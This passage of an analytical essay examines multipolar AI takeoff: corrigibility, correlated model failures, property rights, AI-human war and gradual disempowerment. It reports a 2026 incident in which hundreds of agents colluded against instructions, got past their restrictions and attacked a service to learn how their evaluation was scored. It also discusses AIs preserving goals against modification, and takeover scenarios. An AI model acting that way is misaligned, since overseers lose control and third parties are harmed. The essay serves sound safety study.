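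Dai also sees a conflict between competitiveness and corrigibility, on which Christiano's approach to alignment depends. Human users make many mistakes, including failing to understand complicated strategies. An AI that defers to those mistakes would do much worse than one that understood the users' deeper goals and pursued them with superhuman skill. The corrigible AI would do even worse if unaligned AIs were looking for human errors to exploit.

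Christiano answers that a corrigible AI would not have to wait for its user to understand every strategy. A user could ask it to make money while keeping the user in control of the company and the profits. Dai points out that Christiano had previously described corrigible AIs as following much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspects that Christiano uses "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that such AIs are safe and broadly when arguing that they are competitive.

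According to Christiano, the narrow wishes belong to methods for training an AI within its overseer's abilities. The AI that people finally use would follow the preferences its users would have on reflection, and would learn from an even smarter AI that knows as much as the unaligned AIs about which resources are worth having. Another commenter, riceissa, asks why users would be happy with an AI that follows those preferences, since people who have thought about a question for a long time often disagree with their former selves.

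Dai's objection is strongest during a very fast takeoff. An AI that stops to explain itself grows more slowly, and the earlier table shows how large the loss becomes if it does this in every doubling. An AI that acts on its own prediction of what its users would eventually want can keep up, but its users have to trust that prediction. Christiano and Dai have no measurements of how much growth corrigible AIs would lose. Humans could easily tolerate a 1% loss, but a 25% loss would leave them with very little of the universe.

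### Whether friendliness varies from one AI to another

A global takeoff guarantees a share of friendly AIs only if some AIs turn out friendly when others don't. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being friendly. If a million AIs succeed or fail independently, almost exactly 10% of them will be friendly. If they are all copies of one model, there is a 10% chance that all are friendly and a 90% chance that none are. The global takeoff is then as much of a gamble as a local one, even though nobody is in control.

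Reality is probably somewhere in between, with several lineages of AIs that inherit their goals from different original models. The next table assumes that the lineages are equally large and that each independently has a 10% chance of being friendly.

| Independent lineages | Chance that no AI is friendly | Expected value if a = 1 | Expected value if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
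| 5 | 59% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 million | almost 0% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The number of lineages makes no difference if value is proportional to the share, because the expected share is always 10%. It matters a great deal to people for whom returns diminish, the people Yudkowsky's footnote was meant to encourage. For them, a million AIs from five lineages are much closer to a single AI than to a million independent ones.

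Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, but not how often different AIs have the same bad goals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

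Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree on them more often than if they picked at random. But models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this continues, the most capable AIs will also be among the most alike.

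Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter standard. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and used the other models' behaviour to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They then looked for pairs of models that failed together more often than these estimates predicted.

Tieman and Markou measured how different two models are by collecting both models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressing the text with a standard algorithm. If compressing the two sets of answers together saves a lot of space, they share many patterns. They corrected for the frequency of individual characters so that the measure depended on the order of the text. The most similar pairs of models averaged 0.167 on a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than expected and 1 is the maximum. The most different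 pairs averaged 0.086, which is about half as much excess shared failure but still more than expected.

A simpler measure, which compared the meaning of the answers, did not separate the pairs this way. The average was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. Two AIs that express different opinions may therefore still fail together, so checking whether models talk differently is not enough to secure several independent lineages.

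Correlated errors also make it harder to use AIs to check one another. When Kim and colleagues had some models judge the answers of others, the judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company. An AI that checks whether another AI is friendly might likewise overlook flaws that they share.

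Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even closer match between the forecasts of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On 568 questions about future events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At face value, this means that averaging the three models would reduce errors only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. But part of the correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no misconceptions, because neither could foresee the outcome.

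When most models in a group are wrong, at least one can still be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

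This is somewhat encouraging for Yudkowsky's second claim. People can't use the correct answer unless they can tell which model has it, and a vote doesn't let them do that. But one friendly AI among many would be valuable even if nobody could identify it, as long as it kept its share and used it well. People would need to identify it only to give it more resources or follow its advice.

The comparison between wrong answers and bad goals has limits. A legal question has a correct answer that training can reward, and different models may miss it for different reasons. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could give all of their models bad goals. Copies of a single model are even more alike. But companies write different rules for how their models should behave, and goals could depend on these rules more than factual errors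 do. Researchers could test this by putting models from many companies in situations that encourage disobedience and counting how often they fail in the same ones.

### What the first solution must offer to others

Yudkowsky's third claim is that building even one friendly AI requires someone to solve the technical problem in time. A project that solves it for its own AI secures only that AI's share. To secure more, the project needs a method that others can and will adopt.

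The less a method slows an AI's growth, the more developers adopt it and the less ground their AIs lose afterwards. Suppose developers with half of all resources adopt a method that works. After the 44 doublings in the earlier example, friendly AIs still have 42% of all resources if the method slows their growth by 1%, but only 4.5% if it slows their growth by 10%. A project choosing between two equally reliable methods should therefore prefer one that takes longer to apply at the start over one that permanently slows the AI's growth.

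A method for making AI friendly also has to work on other projects' AIs. This should be easier in Yudkowsky's extreme case of a global takeoff, where AIs are similar. But that similarity also lets a hidden flaw spread, so if every project adopts the same method and it fails, no AI will be friendly.

Whether a single method is worth this risk depends on how reliable it is. With five lineages that each have their own method and a 10% chance of success, the expected value was 0.10 for a = 1 and 0.35 for a = 0.1. A shared method that makes either all AIs friendly or none is therefore better only if its chance of success is above 10% for a = 1, or above 35% for a = 0.1. With 20 lineages and a = 0.1, it would need to be above 70%.

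Suppose the shared method has a 50% chance of success. If one of the five lineages keeps its own method, with its 10% chance, the expected value rises from 0.50 to 0.53 at a = 0.1 but falls to 0.42 at a = 1. Someone who mainly wants to avoid losing everything should therefore prefer that most projects adopt the best method available and a few keep working on something different. Those few must be seriously attempting Friendly AI, because a project that takes no precautions adds little chance of success.

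The third claim sets a time limit because AIs tend to preserve their goals. An AI that already pursues something else has no reason to adopt the method, even if it is easy to adopt. Developers can therefore apply it only to AIs that people can still modify, and can give friendly AIs only the resources that people still control. If unfriendly AIs already controlled 60% of all resources when the method appeared, friendly AIs could start with at most 40% and would have to gain the rest through trade or faster growth. Other projects also need time to test the method and train new models with it. If this takes them two training runs of three months each, the first project has to publish at least six months before its rivals' AIs become too capable for anyone to correct.

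## Global takeoff: protecting humans who cannot keep up

A friendly AI that keeps its share of the universe can look after humans, but in a global takeoff humans also have to live among all the other AIs. Humans will be slower and less capable than almost everyone they deal with. Whether they keep their lives and possessions depends largely on the laws, markets and agreements that the AIs collectively maintain, which could leave humans out even if no AI wishes them harm.

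### How growth could pass humans by

Yudkowsky warns that a global takeoff might not include everyone. Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and brains have no port for installing better algorithms. He compares humans to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital, and which can stay poor indefinitely while the rest of the world gets richer.

Even if someone found a way to adapt some improvements to human brains, an AI with money to invest would probably earn more by improving another AI. Yudkowsky compares investing in humans to sneaking past North Korea's border guards to open a convenience store. This may be possible, but nobody would choose it as an investment unless they cared about North Koreans for their own sake.

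AIs may also leave humans out of agreements, because human intentions are much harder to verify than those of AIs that can read each other's code. The AIs might then settle important matters among themselves. The one way Yudkowsky sees around all these obstacles is for some AIs to want to help humans as an end in itself.

### Hanson's case for institutions

Hanson thinks that law and property can protect people who fall behind, so the values of each AI matter less than Yudkowsky believes. In "Friendly Teams", a post in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson accepts that small groups have at times suddenly gained disproportionate power. He says the people around them judged their friendliness in "the usual human ways". He cannot recall a case in which such power came from tools that rapidly improved each other, and he sees no reason to treat AI as a wholly new kind of problem.

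His post "Total Tech Wars" warns against seeing a new technology as a fight for survival. Every important technology makes some people richer and leaves others worse off, so anyone can describe it as a war. Describing it that way can also start one, because a group that expects its rivals to take everything will stop trading with them and put all its resources into winning, which gives the rivals a reason to do the same. Yet most conflicts in modern societies take place within "systems of peace and property", where the losers keep what they own and the winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains.

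Yudkowsky replied that an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would weigh the gains from trade, which he put at 10, against the gains from taking over the universe, which he put at 1,000. He also thought expectations could create a winner-take-all contest only in cases between two extremes. If technology advances smoothly enough, nobody can take over even if projects share nothing. If it advances in large jumps, as he thought AI would, somebody can take over even if everyone has been sharing. Hanson's argument therefore depends on a global takeoff, in which no AI gets a decisive lead.

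In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson separated the question of how the winners of a race treat the losers from the question of whether the machines cooperate with their makers. On the first, he again recommended that projects exchange shares. His illustration was the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers who finance countries at war, and a banker whose country is under threat can fight or buy control of the attacker. On the second, he thought that makers had good reasons to avoid machines that rebel, and that the main danger came from the most overconfident project leaders. Yudkowsky said the second question was the one that worried him. He argued that even cautious leaders would fail without new mathematics for keeping an AI's values intact through a billion changes to itself.

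Hanson has consistently argued that humans should rely on law more than on AIs' values for protection. In a 2009 post called "Prefer Law to Values", he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, but they can live well if the locals respect their property. In a later debate he pointed out that travellers check crime rates rather than survey the inhabitants' values. He also compared AIs with corporations. Corporations are far better at advertising and product design than any of their customers, but competition and law keep them in check. He wants humans and AIs to share courts, banks and employers, because AIs with separate institutions would lose less by turning against humans.

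This approach is attractive because it can work with selfish AIs. Nobody has to get every part of human values right, as long as an AI loses more than it gains by breaking the law.

### What owners keep and wage earners lose

Suppose these institutions last while the economy grows a thousandfold, and humans start with 1% of all capital. If they earn the same return as everyone else and reinvest all of it, they end with 1% of the capital in an economy a thousand times larger. The table shows what happens if humans spend part of their returns on living while everyone else reinvests everything.

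| Part of their returns that humans spend | Growth of their capital | Their final share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | 1% |
| 10% | 500 times | 0.5% |
| 50% | 32 times | 0.03% |
| All | none | 0.001% |

Earning lower returns shrinks humans' share of capital, just as spending does. If AIs always find better investments and humans grow their capital 10% more slowly, the human share falls to 0.5% even if humans spend nothing. But owners who spend half their returns still become 32 times richer, so they can lose nearly all their influence while their standard of living improves greatly.

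People who live on wages are in a much worse position. An employer has no reason to pay a human more than an AI would cost for the same work, except where customers insist on a human. If an AI can do a job for the $50,000 a year a human earns, and its cost then falls a thousandfold, the job pays $50 a year. Many goods would also get cheaper, but land and energy might not, because AIs would need them too.

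Supporting these people would cost the new economy very little. If the economy were a thousand times larger than today's, a 0.1% tax would raise as much as the whole world produces now. Property law doesn't provide this money, so people without capital need either a government that collects the tax and pays it to them, or shares given to them before their wages collapse.

Even the owners are less secure than they seem. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman considered a future in which digital copies of human brains do all the work. Humans would keep their wealth only if these workers were obedient enough not to take it. But someone who controlled enough obedient workers could use them to take over the world. The same applies to AIs, so humans need AIs that respect property even when their operators order them not to.

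### Whether AIs would respect human property

A possible answer to Shulman is that AIs might respect human property out of self-interest. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* starts with Alaska, whose wealth, apart from federal property, is about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it all, and would easily win any resulting war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then doubt whether their own property was safe. He also cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops. Economic activity collapsed, and within a few years Lenin gave up the attempt to abolish property.

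AIs that robbed humans would likewise have to worry about which of them would be robbed next. Assadi argues that this worry would deter them even after human labour had become worthless and people lived entirely on their investments. He also argues in an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that killing or robbing humans would undermine a property system that is extremely valuable to the AIs themselves.

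However, AIs might trust one another's property rights while denying them to humans. In the 1830s, for example, the United States broke its treaties and took the lands of the Cherokees and other tribes. Assadi replies that this harmed the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were harder to settle. But white Americans kept trusting their own land titles, and the argument works only if robbing humans would make AIs trust one another less.

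Assadi himself describes the conditions in which human property would be at risk. One AI might become so powerful that it needed no economy, or AIs might coordinate well enough to keep the peace among themselves without property rights. They might also come to see it as natural that only AIs can own things. His clearest historical warning is Tasmania, where British settlers suddenly met a small population that had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities with whom the settlers could negotiate. The settlers killed many of the Tasmanians and removed the rest from their land. At the other extreme, Amazon is far better organised than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, but both belong to the same legal system and the man keeps his business.

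Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually, in many organisations that also include humans, and he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 5 to 10%. His argument is therefore weaker for a global takeoff, which would still involve many AIs with reasons to fear one another but could leave them little time to become part of human institutions.

He does offer some reassurance about agreements that exclude humans. Since AIs can't yet read one another's intentions from their code, they might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement. But one party could hide a back door in it, so AIs would still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour, as humans do, and robbing humans would worsen an AI's record.

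Assadi argues that AIs will value the property system only if they own property themselves. Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that current law is likely to trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better at peace. If AIs had the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would lose future trades by attacking. Assadi objects that this proposal, unlike his own, assumes AIs will want to buy human labour.

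Both proposals make attack less attractive by giving AIs something to lose. They also let AIs accumulate wealth independently of humans, and by the arithmetic above, AIs that save more than humans will end up owning nearly everything. Whether humans are then safe depends on what the AIs can legally do with that wealth.

### Bargaining and war

If AIs and humans disagree about who should own what, they can settle or fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model from the study of human wars to AIs whose goals conflict with those of humans and whose power is roughly comparable to that of humans.

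Humans and the AIs dispute a pot of resources. War destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If humans win with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to them and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the AIs. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, war is worth 40% of the pot to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%. If the sides agree about p, there is a division that both prefer to war, because war destroys resources they could have shared.

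| Humans' chance of winning | Part of the pot that war destroys | Human shares that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.08% to 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% to 0.6% |

Humans who hold 1% of everything are safe in the third row but not in the fourth, where the AIs would gain more from a war than they would lose. When humans have almost no chance of winning a war, they can keep about as large a share as the war would destroy. Goldstein does not apply the model to AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, which would lose almost nothing in a conflict. He compares that case to people stepping on anthills. A takeoff could move humans down the table within a few years.

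War can also break out when a settlement is possible in principle. Suppose humans think they have a 50% chance of winning and the AIs think they have an 80% chance. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, humans will insist on at least 40% of it and the AIs on at least 64%, which adds up to more than 100%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between AIs and humans, because test scores are weak evidence of who would win a war, no such war has ever taken place, and many people may assume that AIs can never be more than obedient tools.

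A settlement may also fail because one side expects to become weaker. Suppose the humans' chance of winning a war is 50% this year and will be 10% from next year on. The AIs can't bind themselves to be generous later, so from next year humans can count on only 8% of the resources each year. If humans fight now, they can expect 40% a year, or 1.2 years' worth of resources over three years. If they keep the peace, they get at most 1.16 years' worth, even if the AIs offer them everything this year, because they then get only 8% in each of the next two. No offer the AIs can make this year is therefore enough to prevent war, and the AIs, who can foresee this, may strike first.

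Goldstein points out that some compromises would shift the balance of power. AIs that gained a right to improve themselves would grow stronger, and AIs that accepted an off switch would become weaker. A war may also be hard to limit once it starts. Human enemies often stop at a coastline or refrain from using certain weapons because each expects the other to do the same. AIs may have no civilians or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

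He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and encouraging trade. He also considers giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or a place in democratic politics. A cap would address the shift in power most directly, but Yudkowsky's extremely global takeoff has no global coordination, so nobody could enforce one.

The model's prediction of war depends on the AIs acting together, though it does not require them to have a government. In a global takeoff, an AI that attacked humans would bear the risk itself while others shared the gains. Assadi asks why the fighting would pit AIs against humans, since mixed alliances are just as possible. Friendly AIs make such alliances more likely, because at least some AIs would have a reason to side with humans beyond what humans could offer them.

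### Losing control without a war

Humans could also lose everything through ordinary competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies replacing their managers with AIs because companies that do so grow faster. These companies increasingly trade with one another. At first their shareholders become rich, and regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time people are certain that the companies no longer serve them, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to everyone's basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

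None of the AIs in this story sets out to kill anyone. Critch argues that making one of them friendly would not change the ending, because another company would take over its role. The advantage of growing faster drives the process, whichever company has it.

Christiano objected that AIs working for shareholders would tell them what was going on, and that such a rich economy could keep humans alive at very little cost. Critch agreed that the cost would be small in the long run, but thought that early in a takeoff, companies pursuing only power could quickly outcompete companies with any other goal. So they disagree partly about how much concern for humans slows a company's growth.

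Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs fill these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People may still vote and own shares, but AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws, and media produced by AIs could influence how people vote. Losing influence in one area would then make it harder for people to keep their influence in the others.

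The 0.1% tax to support people without capital would be easy to afford, but a government that no longer depended on its citizens' work might not collect it for them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need of their citizens' consent. But Norway, which was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, has shared the revenue widely.

Critics ask why people with votes, property and friendly AI advisers would let themselves gradually lose power, when they would have many chances to notice and reverse the loss. Advisers that don't warn them aren't friendly, so that case is the familiar alignment problem. If a few powerful people ignore the warnings and block any remedy, the problem is the concentration of power.

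The criticism is persuasive for a slow transition. In a fast one, people may have far fewer chances to react, since an economy that doubled every month would double 48 times between elections held four years apart. Competition between countries could also keep people from acting on good advice. A country that limits its AI companies to protect its citizens grows more slowly than one that doesn't, and may come to depend on the faster-growing country. Friendly advisers could explain this problem to everyone, but solving it would take an agreement between countries.

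### Rules for a population of AIs

Most safety tests examine one AI at a time, so they would miss problems that arise only when AIs interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts these problems by the AIs' goals. AIs that want the same thing may fail to coordinate, like two cars that swerve in the same direction to avoid each other. AIs with different goals may come into conflict. AIs may also collude, which means cooperating when people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high. Making AIs better at cooperating is therefore not always safe for humans.

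Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make such failures more likely, including hidden information, competitive selection and the inability to make binding promises. A group of AIs may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. They therefore want developers to test AIs in groups as well as alone.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unplanned example of AIs coordinating against instructions, since the OpenAI agents behind it were supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined it.

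This incident is evidence against relying on instructions alone to keep AIs from working together. It also counts somewhat against Hanson's hope that AIs will act within the law, since these agents ignored a company's property rights during a test. But the agents all came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AIs with different owners and goals would work together. METR also found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored, so it was not a rebellion against humans. Some 500 agents did not take part, but this is only partly reassuring, because an agent can stay out of an attack without warning anyone.

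Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose controls for groups of AIs in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised AIs, none of which is generally intelligent by itself, so evaluating each AI separately would not reveal it. They propose letting AIs trade in "sandbox economies", markets with a controlled boundary to the rest of the world. The operators would keep auditable records, track each AI's reputation and design the market so that harmful behaviour was unprofitable. Humans would oversee what crossed the boundary.

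These rules resemble the institutions that Hanson trusts, except that someone would have to design them before AIs depended on them. They also depend on the boundary holding, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got past the restrictions on them. A market with strict controls also loses business to one without them, unless the controls apply everywhere or AIs value membership enough to accept them.

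### When friendly AIs can defend humans

If some AIs break the rules anyway, friendly AIs may have to protect humans directly. How many friendly AIs this takes depends on how many resources defence requires compared with attack. Suppose the other AIs spend 1% of their resources on attacking humans, and friendly AIs spend 10% of theirs on defence. Let c be the amount that defenders must spend to stop one unit of attack. If friendly AIs control a share x of all resources, they can hold out as long as 0.1x ≥ 0.01c(1 − x).

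| Cost of stopping one unit of attack | Share that friendly AIs need |
|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 1% |
| 1 unit | 9% |
| 10 units | 50% |
| 100 units | 91% |

Yudkowsky's one friendly AI in a million could not protect humans on Earth by itself under any of these assumptions about the resources defense requires. It would need help from AIs that weren't friendly but wanted to keep the peace for their own sake. Suppose 99% of all AIs used 1% of their resources to stop crime, and the other 1% of AIs used 1% of theirs to attack. The defenders would devote 99 times as many resources to defense as the attackers devoted to attack, so they could hold out even if stopping an attack took 99 times as many resources as making it. The friendly AI might help most by persuading the others to count attacks on humans as crimes.

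Chan and colleagues explain why the balance between attack and defence differs between fields. In computer security, defence might keep pace with attack because AIs could repair weaknesses as quickly as other AIs exploited them. Biology is more dangerous. AIs could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while someone has to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person. Humans are also vulnerable to diseases that can't harm an AI, so an AI attacker would risk little from its own weapon.

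Wider access to AI therefore has mixed effects. It gives more defenders the means to resist an AI or a government that tries to take over, and Chan and colleagues mention that it could help preserve checks on power. In fields where attack takes fewer resources than defense, it also gives more attackers the means to do harm. Friendly AIs could partly compensate by stockpiling protective equipment, installing better air filters and having factories ready to produce vaccines before an attack. If a vaccination campaign takes six months and the AI economy doubles every month, an attacker whose resources grow at the same rate will have 64 times as much at the end of the campaign as at the start.
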